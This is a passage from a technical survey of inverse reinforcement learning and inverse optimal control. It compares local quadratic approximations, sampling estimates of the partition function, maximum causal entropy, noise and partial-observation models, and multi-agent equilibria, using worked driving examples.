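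### Global rewards from local demonstrations

Levine and Koltun made globally optimal demonstrations by solving the task on a grid and refining the resulting paths. For locally optimal ones, they started from random actions and improved them by continuous optimisation. They ran each test eight times with random starting states. To score a learned reward, they computed the globally optimal paths under it from 32 new starting states. They then measured how much less true reward those paths earned than the best possible paths, so a reward that is right only near the demonstrations can score badly.

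Both variants of the method converged to the correct policy from either kind of demonstration, and the weighted sum of features needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process. Two earlier methods did not converge to it from the locally optimal demonstrations, however many they were given. The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues treats a poor path as evidence of a preference, as with the driver on the river road, and running it on a grid added further errors. Dvijotham and Todorov's method learns a value function. Levine and Koltun attribute its failure mainly to the value features, which did not give the reward enough structure to generalize to unvisited parts of the plane.

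Locally optimal paths could reveal the whole reward here because the features tied its local shape to its height. A Gaussian bump of height $w$ and width $s$ has a downward curvature of $w/s^2$ at its top, so an analyst who knows $s$ and can infer the curvature also knows the height. The slopes help too, because actions carry a penalty and the effort an agent spends on a climb shows how much reward the climb gains. With demonstrations from random starting points, most of the 25 weights are likely to affect the reward's shape near at least one path. Fitting an unrestricted quadratic around each path would not have recovered the whole reward, because it would not constrain the reward anywhere else.

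Levine and Koltun tested worse features on a simulated robot arm. The demonstrator sets the torque at each joint, and the reward depends on the position of the arm's tip. On a two-link arm, they replaced the grid of Gaussians with the tip's coordinates. A weighted sum of coordinates is a tilted plane, which has no peak, and only the Gaussian-process variant recovered the reward. They also added links to the arm to increase the number of state dimensions. Their method's processing time grew moderately and the learned rewards became only slightly worse, while the processing time of Dvijotham and Todorov's method grew exponentially.

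### Three styles of human driving

Levine and Koltun took human data from a driving simulator with continuous control of the pedals and steering. They fitted the Gaussian-process variant to sixteen 13-second examples of each of three styles: an aggressive driver who cuts other cars off, an evasive driver who goes fast but keeps clear of others, and a tailgater. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and Gaussians around the other cars. Nobody knows the true reward of a human driver, so they compared drives optimised under the learned reward with held-out human drives from the same starting states. "Close" in the table means within two car-lengths.

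| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun describe the statistics as similar, which is fair for the aggressive driver but overstates the match for the tailgater. The learned tailgater drove 15% slower than the human and never got close in front of another car. Perhaps the human sometimes overtook one car to follow another. Following and overtaking are separate local optima, which a local fit has trouble comparing. A missing feature could also produce this mismatch, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

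### Two peaks of equal curvature

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of a wide road and can pass on the left or the right. Let $u$ be its sideways position as it passes. The reward has one peak on each side. The peaks are far apart and have the same downward curvature $c$, but the right-hand peak is higher by $\Delta = 3$.

Under the exact maximum entropy model, the probability of each side is proportional to the integral of the exponentiated reward around its peak, which is $e^{\text{height}}\sqrt{2\pi/c}$. The square roots cancel, so

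$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{3}} \approx 4.7\%.$$

Suppose the analyst sees ten demonstrations, all on the left because the driver was already on that side and made only small adjustments. The exact model gives ten left-hand passes a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion if $\Delta = 3$, 1 in 1,024 if $\Delta = 0$, and about 62% if $\Delta = -3$. The log likelihood of the ten choices is $-10\log(1+e^{\Delta})$, which keeps rising as $\Delta$ falls. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes the estimate of $\Delta$ past zero and down without limit, and more demonstrations on the left strengthen the error.

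The quadratic approximation gives each demonstration near the left-hand peak $u^*$ a log probability of

$$-\tfrac12 c\,(u-u^*)^2 + \tfrac12\log\frac{c}{2\pi}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ doesn't appear in the approximation, so the demonstrations provide no information about it, misleading or otherwise. If the fit includes a penalty on large weights and $\Delta$ is one of them, the penalty sets it to zero. A car that plans with this reward will then treat the two sides as equally good.

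If the driver really does compare both sides, the local method loses useful information because it does not use how often the driver chooses each one. After 95 passes on the right and 5 on the left, the exact model estimates the gap as $\log(95/5) \approx 2.9$, close to the truth.

The approximation misses the gap in height between the peaks because their curvatures are equal. If the peaks were Gaussian features of width 1 with heights 5 and 2, their curvatures would also be 5 and 2, and demonstrations at both peaks would reveal the difference of 3. Demonstrations at the lower peak alone would still give no information about the higher one.

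### Obstacles and reference trajectories

The method makes no use of global optimality, and Levine and Koltun acknowledge that it also needs smooth features, a fixed number of time steps and deterministic dynamics. In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when a robot arm can reach around an obstacle in several ways, as it often can. During learning, the quadratic approximation is centred on the demonstration. In a new scene there is no demonstration, and a planner that starts from the wrong trajectory may settle on a motion that people find unacceptable.

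In their alternative, they choose the coarse route on a graph. They sample 210,000 arm configurations around the straight line from start to goal, connect each to its 15 nearest neighbours, and map each human demonstration to a similar path through the graph. They can then fit the maximum entropy model on the graph by dynamic programming. For a new scene, they build a new graph, sample paths under the learned reward, and smooth them with a local optimiser.

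Tests of the graph method used robot arms with seven joints and about 50 demonstrations per task. In the hardest task, the arm had to carry a cup upright without passing over a laptop or other electronics. A planner that only avoided obstacles spent 17.3% of its path above electronics, compared with 1.2% for the graph method and 2.1% for people. When the local optimiser used the learned reward but started from random paths, the figure was 3.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the learned reward, although finding a good reference trajectory also helped.

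Byravan and colleagues also tried learning the reward with the local optimiser and no graph, but this failed to converge, even when they started from the reward that the graph method had learned. They expected Levine and Koltun's method to have similar trouble but did not run it. The failed learner is weak evidence for this, because it re-planned a trajectory for each set of weights, and a small change in the weights can make a planner jump from one side of an obstacle to the other. Levine and Koltun's method avoids these jumps because it stays at the demonstration. However, it could not have used the roughly 100 features in these tasks without smoothing, because they were binary.

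### Estimating the partition function by sampling

Other methods look beyond the demonstration by estimating $Z$ from sampled trajectories. If $q$ is the probability density from which the analyst draws $M$ action sequences $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(M)}$, the importance-sampling estimate is

$$Z \approx \frac1M \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(u^{(j)}))}{q(u^{(j)})}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate of $Z$ is right on average if $q$ covers every trajectory that contributes to $Z$, but it can be very unreliable. In the obstacle example, suppose $q$ has the right shape around each peak but puts 99% of its samples on the left. A sample on the right then gets about 2,000 times the weight of one on the left. With 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none falls on the right, in which case the estimate is about 21 times too small. If exactly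 one falls on the right, it has 95% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 1.1, meaning that the 100 samples are equivalent to about 1.1 equally weighted ones.

The problem can be as bad in practice. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an effective sample size of 1.24 from 131,072 samples on a forward control task with a one-dimensional action.

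The ideal $q$ is proportional to $\exp(R)$, but the analyst doesn't know $R$ in advance. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore improve the sampler and the reward together. They start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations, run it on the robot, and use all the trajectories so far to update the reward, which is a neural network. Then they adjust the controller towards higher reward, limiting how much it changes, and repeat. This needs no model of the dynamics, because the robot supplies the trajectories.

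Finn and colleagues used 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task to teach a real robot to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. The robot always succeeded with the plate, whereas an earlier method with a fixed sampler never did. On the pouring task, a controller trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time when the target cup was in a new position. When they kept the learned reward but trained a new controller from scratch, success fell to 34%. They conclude that on complex tasks the learned rewards explain the demonstrations only locally, and report that no earlier sampling method in their comparison learned a good global reward either. Their sampler produces Gaussian distributions over trajectories, so it would tend to settle on one side of our obstacle.

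*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, still describes $Z$ as the main computational challenge. It also says that earlier methods with deep networks needed both several long demonstrations and sampled trajectories.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, avoid importance weights by sampling from the model itself. Their method, Langevin dynamics, repeatedly moves the actions uphill and adds noise:

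$$u_{s+1} = u_s + \tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\nabla R(u_s) + \delta z_s,$$

where $s$ counts the updates, $\delta$ is the step size and $z_s$ is standard Gaussian noise. After 64 updates they compare the features of the sampled drive with those of the recorded one and change the weights to bring them closer. In principle the noise can carry a sample from one peak to another, but 64 short steps will rarely cross a deep valley.

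### Comparisons on real driving data

Xu and colleagues compared their method, which uses Langevin sampling, with the quadratic approximation on two sets of highway data. On the set with more interaction between cars, the error in predicted position after four seconds was 4.53 metres for the quadratic approximation and 1.86 for Langevin sampling. The quadratic approximation barely improved on assuming that every car kept its speed and went straight, which gave an error of 4.92 metres. On the other set, the errors after three seconds were 0.99 metres for the quadratic approximation, 0.64 for Langevin sampling and 1.02 for the constant-speed assumption.

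Xu and colleagues attribute the larger errors of the quadratic (Laplace) approximation to its inaccuracy for complex costs. But when they replaced the random samples with a single optimised trajectory, the four-second error was 1.87 metres, almost the same as with sampling. Covering more of the integral therefore explains little of the improvement on that dataset. A likelier reason is that both of their versions generate a new trajectory during training, starting from simple default controls, and correct the reward when that trajectory goes wrong. The test requires the same kind of trajectory, which the quadratic approximation never generates during training.

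Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) got a much better result from the quadratic approximation in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*. They compared four estimates of $Z$ on recorded drives through roundabouts, training on 80 examples of cars driving freely and 150 of pairs of cars merging. Their sampler draws a set of smooth, collision-free paths once, before training. Where two cars meet, the set includes paths in which a car yields and paths in which it goes first. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, on the roads used for training and on new ones.

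| Estimate of $Z$ | Free driving | Free driving, new road | Merging | Merging, new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths sampled once | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Quadratic approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

In free driving on familiar roads, the quadratic approximation was nearly as good as sampling. In merging, its error was twice as large. The two-peak example would predict this, since yielding and going first are separate peaks, but the single-trajectory method did equally badly, and Wu and colleagues didn't test the explanation. They also found that the quadratic approximation was sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features, and that its Hessian caused numerical problems. These weaknesses may partly explain why it did so poorly for Xu and colleagues. Guided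 cost learning had to learn its own features from a small dataset, while the other methods received hand-made ones, so its large errors are weak evidence about the quality of its estimate of $Z$.

### Samples from an optimal control solver

Researchers have recently looked for informative trajectories farther from the demonstration. A 2025 method by Mehrdad and colleagues samples them from an optimal control solver. It learned a reward for a simulated seven-joint arm among four boxes using 14 trajectories, while two other methods that started from noisy copies of the demonstration used 20 and 55. Under the true cost, the new method's motion was 14% worse than the optimum. The method that used 55 trajectories was 18% worse, and the one that used 20 never reached the target. Some of the solver's early trajectories went straight through the boxes, which provided examples of what to avoid that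 small changes to the demonstration could not supply.

Distant samples also bring back the assumption that the demonstrations are globally optimal. At our obstacle, the solver might return a trajectory that passes on the right while all the demonstrations go left. The fit would then lower the reward for passing on the right, even if the driver never considered that side.

*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) applies the solver-based method to 15 people reaching for a bar from five starting postures. The cost function combines seven terms, such as joint acceleration and torque, with weights that change during the movement. The paper reports that using one set of these weights for everyone cuts the error in joint angles from 15.4 to 11.2 degrees, or about 27%, compared with fixed weights fitted to individual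 subjects. But the errors it lists for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, which would make the reduction about 20%. The comparison also changes both the learning method and whether the weights can vary over time, so it can't show how much the new samples contributed. Neither of these two papers tests the quadratic approximation.

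## Random transitions, motor noise and partial observation

So far, we have assumed that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Gusts of wind, ice and unsteady hands can change the result, so the driver's actions don't fully determine the trajectory, and a good decision can turn out badly.

### Luck mistaken for choice

Suppose a driver can stay on the main road or take a shortcut over a level crossing. The barrier is up half the time, and the shortcut then saves one minute. When the barrier is down, the shortcut adds nine minutes, so on average it adds four minutes. The reward is $\theta$ per minute saved.

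The simplest way to extend the maximum entropy model to this case is to multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions:

$$P(\text{path} \mid x_0) \propto \exp(R(\text{path})) \prod_t P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_t).$$

With $\theta = 1$, the main road gets a weight of 1, the shortcut with the barrier up gets $\tfrac12 e \approx 1.36$, and the shortcut with the barrier down gets almost nothing. The model therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut on 58% of trips and almost never finds the barrier down. No driver could do this, because the barrier is down on half of all attempts.

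Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to the transition probabilities. When these are moved inside the exponential, a probability of one half becomes a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ units of reward, as if the driver could choose to have the barrier up by accepting that penalty. In their example, the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one $-100$, and the model can still assign the gamble a higher probability.

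The same error distorts the estimated weight. Suppose the analyst records 100 trips: 98 on the main road and two by the shortcut, once with the barrier up and once with it down. We should expect about these counts if the true weight is 1. The path-based model fits them best with $\theta \approx 0.2$, which describes a driver who hardly minds delay, and even then it predicts the shortcut on 41% of trips.

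### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fix this by changing which entropy the analyst maximises. The entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the transitions, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls a bonus that draws the modelled agent towards unpredictable places. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, each given what the agent knows at that moment:

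$$H = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_t(u_t \mid x_{t-1})\big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at step $t$. Among the policies that reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the most causal entropy. They prove that it has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, when states come to light one at a time. The principle is still in use, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies it to very large populations.

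The chosen policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Let $Q_t(x_{t-1}, u_t)$ be the value of an action and $W_t(x_t)$ the value of what comes after step $t$, with $W_T = 0$. Working backwards,

$$Q_t(x_{t-1}, u_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_t, u_t) + W_t(x_t)\big], \qquad W_{t-1}(x) = \log \int \exp Q_t(x, u)\, du,$$

$$\pi_t(u \mid x) = \exp\big(Q_t(x, u) - W_{t-1}(x)\big).$$

This equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of an integral, which behaves like a softened maximum. It also averages over luck before exponentiating, which matters for the level crossing. With $\theta = 1$, the main road has value 0 and the shortcut $-4$, so the driver takes the shortcut on 1.8% of trips. The path-based model exponentiates before averaging, which gives the shortcut a value of $\log(\tfrac12 e + \tfrac12 e^{-9}) \approx +0.31$.

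The log probability of a demonstration is now

$$\sum_t \big[Q_t(x_{t-1}, u_t) - W_{t-1}(x_{t-1})\big] + \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, u_t).$$

If the analyst knows the dynamics, the second sum does not depend on the reward weights and drops out of the fit, which then uses only the product of the action probabilities at each step. For the 100 trips, this fit gives $\theta \approx 0.97$. When the transitions are deterministic, the values of successive steps cancel and leave $R(u) - W_0(x_0)$, which is the earlier model with $Z = \exp W_0(x_0)$.

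Suppose the barrier had been up both times. The likelihood would still give 0.97, because it depends only on the choices. Matching features would fail, because the recorded trips would save 0.02 minutes each on average, and no policy can save time on average when the shortcut loses four minutes. Gleave and Toyer show that matching features and maximising likelihood agree when the recorded transitions occur with their true frequencies, which is only approximately true in a finite dataset. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by computing the demonstrator's average features from the known transition probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes.

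They also compared the two kinds of model on simulated pursuit games, in which three agents moved around a four-by-four grid and a move could fail up to 80% of the time. The causal model predicted the agents' next actions consistently better than the path-based one.

### Gusts of wind and noisy muscles

In the linear-quadratic problem, random gusts leave the best policy unchanged. Add a gust $\sigma\varepsilon_t$ to the lane-keeping dynamics, where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal noise, so that $x_t = a x_{t-1} + b u_t + \sigma\varepsilon_t$. The expected value of the next state is then

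$$\mathbb{E}[-p_t x_t^2] = -p_t (a x_{t-1} + b u_t)^2 - p_t \sigma^2 .$$

The gust adds only the last term, which the driver's action cannot affect, so the feedback gain and the scatter of the actions don't change. Ziebart and colleagues give the same result for any number of state dimensions. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect 100-step demonstrations of hovering. A controller optimised for the learned cost did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. A controller optimised for a cost from an earlier method, which looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations exactly optimal, did poorly.

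The analyst still has to account for the gusts. Suppose the car starts one metre off centre and the driver makes a single correction, with reward $-(x_1^2 + u^2)$. The best correction is $-0.5$. The driver makes it, and then a gust pushes the car 0.4 metres further out. Levine and Koltun's formula takes its derivatives along the recorded path, gust included, as if the driver had known that the gust was coming. A driver who knew would have corrected by $-0.7$, so the formula gives a missed reward of 0.08, even though the driver made the best correction possible without knowing about the gust. Over many such trips, with gusts that have a standard deviation of 0.4, the fitted gain is 0.43 instead of 0.5. The analyst then concludes that deviation matters only about three quarters as much as steering, although the driver weighs them equally.

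An analyst who knows the dynamics can correct this with little extra computation. In the likelihood recursion, $v_t$ is the gradient of the value at the recorded state. Replacing it with $v_t - V_t w_t$, where $w_t$ is the recorded state minus the predicted one, gives the gradient at the state the driver had reason to expect.

Noise in the muscles is different, because it grows with the size of the movement. A driver who yanks the wheel is less precise than one who nudges it. Let the car's next position be

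$$x' = x + u(1 + s\varepsilon),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the noise, and let the cost be $q x'^2 + c u^2$, so that $c$ is the price of effort. The expected cost is

$$q(x+u)^2 + (c + q s^2)\,u^2 .$$

The noise acts exactly like an extra price of effort, $q s^2$. The best action is $u = -kx$, with

$$k = \frac{q}{q + c + q s^2}.$$

With $q = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, the gain is 0.5. A driver with no motor noise and $c = 1$ has the same gain, so an observer who ignores the noise infers $c = 1$, twice the true weight on effort.

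The analyst can tell the two drivers apart by the scatter of the car's next position. After a correction of $-0.5$, the noisy driver's car lands with a standard deviation of 0.35 metres around its expected position, whereas the steady driver's car lands exactly there. The scatter of the actions does not help, because under the maximum entropy model its variance is $1/(2(q + c + q s^2))$, which is 0.25 for both drivers. If there are also gusts, the analyst can separate their effect from motor noise by checking whether the scatter in position grows with the correction.

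A sequence of corrections can also reveal the noise. When two corrections remain, the noisy driver's gain for the first is 0.55 and the steady driver's is 0.6. Far from the end of the drive, each driver's gain is nearly constant, and a model without noise can again reproduce the noisy driver's behaviour with some choice of effort penalty.

The mistake does no harm if the analyst only wants to predict the same driver in the same car. But a robot with precise motors that adopted the inferred reward would correct half of each deviation, whereas the driver's true reward calls for correcting two thirds. If the robot starts one metre off centre, this raises the true cost from 0.333 to 0.375.

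The same difficulty arises in large populations. *Inverse reinforcement learning for indefinite mean-field social optimization with multiplicative noise* (2026) allows noise that depends on both state and action, which changes the Riccati equations. Its algorithm finds weights that reproduce the expert's feedback gains but may differ from the expert's own weights.

### When the analyst sees neither the actions nor the perceptions

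People also act on imperfect information. If the analyst knows what the person saw, maximum causal entropy needs little change, since the history of observations can take the place of the state. Ziebart and colleagues applied this to a simulated mechanic who tests and replaces parts of a car that will not start. Their model predicted the mechanic's next step better than counts of past choices did, even when the counts were based on ten times as much data.

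An analyst who films someone reaching for a cup knows much less. The film shows where the hand went, but not the commands to the muscles or where the person thought the hand was. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, developed a method for this situation. They assume that the agent receives a noisy observation at each step, updates a belief about the state, and acts on that belief. The unknown parameters can include the noise in the senses and muscles as well as the weights in the cost. The likelihood of the recorded states is

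$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid x_0) = \prod_t P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the whole past because earlier movements carry information about what the agent believes. Computing these factors exactly is intractable for nonlinear systems, but the state and the belief together depend only on their values one step earlier. Straub and colleagues therefore track both with a Gaussian approximation.

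They first linearise the dynamics around the recorded path. This requires actions, so they find the ones that would best produce each recorded movement without noise, and use them only for the linearisation. One backward pass then gives the agent's feedback gains, as in the Riccati recursion. An extended Kalman filter, the standard way to update a Gaussian belief in a nonlinear system, describes how the agent's belief changes with each observation. The policy can also include the random choices of the maximum causal entropy model. (The soft Bellman equation in the paper's appendix has a minus sign before the expected future value where it needs a plus.)

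The analyst then computes the likelihood in one forward pass. At each step, the analyst predicts a joint Gaussian for the next state and the agent's next belief, evaluates the predicted density of the state that occurred, and uses that state to update the estimate of the agent's belief.

Lane keeping shows why the revision matters. Suppose a car is one metre off centre, and the analyst estimates that the driver believes the distance is one metre, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The driver corrects half the believed distance, and unsteady hands add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst therefore expects the car to end up 0.5 metres off centre, with a variance of $0.5^2 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, but it ends up at 0.7. Unsteady hands may explain some of the shortfall, but most likely the driver thought the car was only 0.8 metres off. The analyst then expects the driver to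 undercorrect again, unless a new look at the road has changed the belief. A method that does not model beliefs would have to attribute repeated undercorrection to a large effort penalty in the driver's reward function.

Straub and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, walking toward a target while judging its distance and direction imperfectly, swinging a pendulum upright, and moving a cart sideways while balancing a pole. For each task they drew 100 sets of parameters (the penalties on effort and on moving at the end, the motor noise and the observation noise) and simulated 50 trajectories per set. The baseline used maximum causal entropy with the same reconstructed actions but no model of the agent's beliefs. The table gives the median relative error of the estimates as a fraction.

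| Task | With belief tracking | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These differences are large, but the comparison favors the method in two ways. The errors include the noise parameters, which the baseline estimated badly even when it received the true actions, so the medians do not measure how well it recovered the costs alone. The simulated agents also planned and updated their beliefs with the same approximations that the method assumes. The results show that the method can recover the parameters of such agents, but they do not show that people plan and update their beliefs this way.

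Each fit took between 31 and 140 seconds on one processor core. On the reaching task, linearising around the recorded path took 129 seconds, longer than the 103 seconds for planning afresh and differentiating only through the last iteration, although linearising was meant to save time by avoiding repeated planning. The two methods gave similar estimates.

### Seeking light or seeking information

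The most interesting test asks why an agent goes where it goes. In the light-dark task, an agent has to reach a target in a room with a light at horizontal position 5. Its observation of its own position is

$$y_t = x_t + \sigma\,|x_{t,1} - 5|\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_{t,1}$ is the horizontal coordinate, so the agent sees well only near the light. It may walk to the light first, find out where it is, and then go to the target. But an agent that simply likes light would take a similar path. Straub and colleagues represent this liking by a running cost $c\,(x_{t,1} - 5)^2$.

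They simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with $c = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, which went to the light only for information. Their method recovered values close to both. The baseline found the target correctly but explained the detour as a preference for the bright side of the room. This case resembles the driver by the river, but this agent has a good reason for its detour, and the baseline cannot represent that reason.

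A larger test in the paper's appendix is less favourable to the new method. Over 100 random sets of parameters, the two methods estimated $c$ about equally well, and the baseline was more accurate about the target. The new method was clearly better only at estimating $\sigma$. However, $c$ was at least 0.01 in every set, so the test never included an agent with no liking for light, which is the case where the baseline had gone wrong. It therefore remains unclear how often an analyst would mistake curiosity for preference.

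Straub and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the method. A Gaussian cannot represent the belief that the cup is either on the left or on the right. The analyst must supply the form of the dynamics and the noise, and the fit will probably not work with many parameters. If iterative linearisation cannot solve the agent's forward problem, it probably cannot solve the inverse problem.

### Tying the price of effort to the noise

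Some methods remove the ambiguity between noise and effort by assumption. Dvijotham and Todorov use a class of problems in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Without control, the next state follows the passive dynamics $p(x' \mid x)$. The agent can impose any other distribution $\pi(x' \mid x)$ that gives no weight to impossible transitions, but pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average of $\log(\pi/p)$ under $\pi$. If $r(x)$ is the reward for being in a state and $W(x)$ now stands for the best total from that state on, including $r(x)$, the solution is

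$$\pi(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x' \mid x)\, e^{W(x')}}{\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{W(y)}}, \qquad W(x) = r(x) + \log \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, e^{W(y)} .$$

The second equation is linear in $e^{W}$, hence the name linearly solvable. The first gives the probability of each recorded transition, and the logarithm of that probability is concave in $W$. The analyst can therefore fit $W$ without planning and then compute $r$ from the second equation.

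In this class, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the passive dynamics times its exponentiated reward. This is the path-based model that failed at the level crossing because drivers cannot lift the barriers. It is correct when an agent can change the transition probabilities subject to this penalty, as a driver can by steering against the wind.

In continuous time, the penalty on effort becomes $\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, so halving the noise quadruples the penalty. Dvijotham and Todorov point out that the analyst can account for this scaling by rescaling the reward for states, but the noise must still act through the same channels as the controls, and effort in a noisier channel must carry a smaller penalty. Muscles don't meet this last condition, since stronger commands make them noisier without reducing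 the penalty on effort.

Where the assumption roughly holds, the method works well. On a grid world with ordinary discrete actions that succeeded 90% of the time, the policy it produced performed 6% worse than the optimal one on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% worse on one of size 40. The path-based maximum entropy method took about 20 times longer to reach the same result. These tests used exact visit frequencies, as if the data were unlimited. With 12,000 recorded transitions of a swinging pendulum, learning a separate value for each state did poorly, but ten Gaussian features with adjustable centres and widths recovered the value function quite accurately.

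*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) also ties effort to noise. It assumes that the demonstrator intends an action $u$ but executes it with added Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma$, and it penalizes effort in proportion to $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u$. The method learns a neural-network cost function for states from recorded states alone. At each moment, the algorithm samples many short action sequences, weights them by how well they do under the current cost function, and compares the states they visit with the next $K$ steps of the demonstrations. It then updates the cost function, executes one action and repeats from the new state. The comparison is local in time, unlike the quadratic approximation, which is local in the space of trajectories.

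If the window is too short, it misses the later benefits of an action, and the analyst learns a poor reward. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a window of 5 steps levelled off at a score of about 1,100, while a window of 20 steps reached 3,072, compared with the expert's 3,222. A window of 100 steps reached 3,083 but needed more than ten times as many simulated steps.

With strong noise in the demonstrations, the method reached 96% of the expert's score on Hopper, compared with 43% for f-IRL, the strongest of three rival methods. Without noise the two were about equal. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method reached 91% of the expert's score under strong noise, but that score was low because the noise had cut it from 5,759 to 253. Rewards learned without noise were less effective when noise was added later. On a two-legged walker, a controller trained afresh on such a reward under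 strong noise reached 69% of the expert's noise-free score, compared with 22% for f-IRL. All these tests added noise only to the actions, and the dynamics were otherwise deterministic. The paper derives an extension to random dynamics but does not test it.

### Estimates that converge with more data

Recent work has asked whether the estimate becomes correct as the number of demonstrations grows. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, assume that the agent exactly maximises its expected discounted reward. A reward $r$ then explains the behaviour if there is a value function $V$ such that

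$$V(x) \ge r(x, u) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x, u]$$

for every state and action, with equality for the pairs that the agent visits. Here $\alpha$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Both the weights of the reward and the function $V$ enter these conditions linearly. If polynomials approximate $V$, finding them is a convex problem with no poor local optima and no planning in an inner loop. The analyst has to rule out trivial answers, since a constant reward satisfies the conditions for any behaviour.

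Wang and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data and the polynomial degree grow, the demonstrated policy becomes optimal for the estimated reward. The estimated weights converge to the true ones only if no other weights explain the behaviour. In simulations of an inverted pendulum, controllers built from the estimates performed better in unfamiliar states and under errors in the assumed dynamics than controllers that copied the demonstrated actions.

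The original proof excludes deterministic dynamics because it requires the distribution of the next state to change smoothly with the action. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) weakens this condition enough to include them, and also allows for recording errors. If a sensor adds noise of known variance to a position, the average squared position in the data is too large by that variance. The method uses the known noise distribution and the dynamics to correct such averages before it estimates the reward. Unlike the sensory noise that Straub and colleagues model, this recording noise does not affect the agent's behaviour.

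Both papers by Wang and colleagues drop the assumption of local optimality. The 2025 paper criticises methods based on first-order conditions because they find rewards for which the demonstrations are only locally optimal, so a controller that plans with such a reward may behave quite differently from the demonstrator. This objection is fair when the demonstrator is an optimised machine. But the inequality above would again lead to the mistaken conclusion that the driver on the river road loves rivers, because it covers every action, including the turn onto the motorway.

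## Extending the quadratic approximation to several agents

In every example so far, one driver has acted alone. On a busy road, the best moment to merge depends on whether the car behind will brake, which in turn depends on the merge. A recording of the two cars therefore reflects two reward functions. To infer either one, the analyst has to assume something about how each driver took the other into account.

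### Nash and local Nash equilibrium

With several agents, the total reward $R_i(u_i, u_{-i})$ of agent $i$ depends on its own actions $u_i$ and on everyone else's, $u_{-i}$. No agent can pick its best actions without some idea of what the others will do, so game theorists replace the optimum with an equilibrium. The actions $u^*$ are a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating alone:

$$R_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^*) \ge R_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } u_i .$$

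Suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane and need one metre of extra space between them. Driver $i$ moves over by $u_i$ metres and receives

$$R_i = -(1 - u_1 - u_2)^2 - c_i u_i^2 ,$$

where $c_i$ measures the driver's dislike of moving over. With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, the best reply to the other driver's $u_j$ is $(1-u_j)/2$, and the two replies are consistent when each driver moves over by a third of a metre. The pair could do better. If both moved over by 0.4 metres, each would get $-0.20$ instead of $-0.22$, but then either driver could gain by moving over only 0.3.

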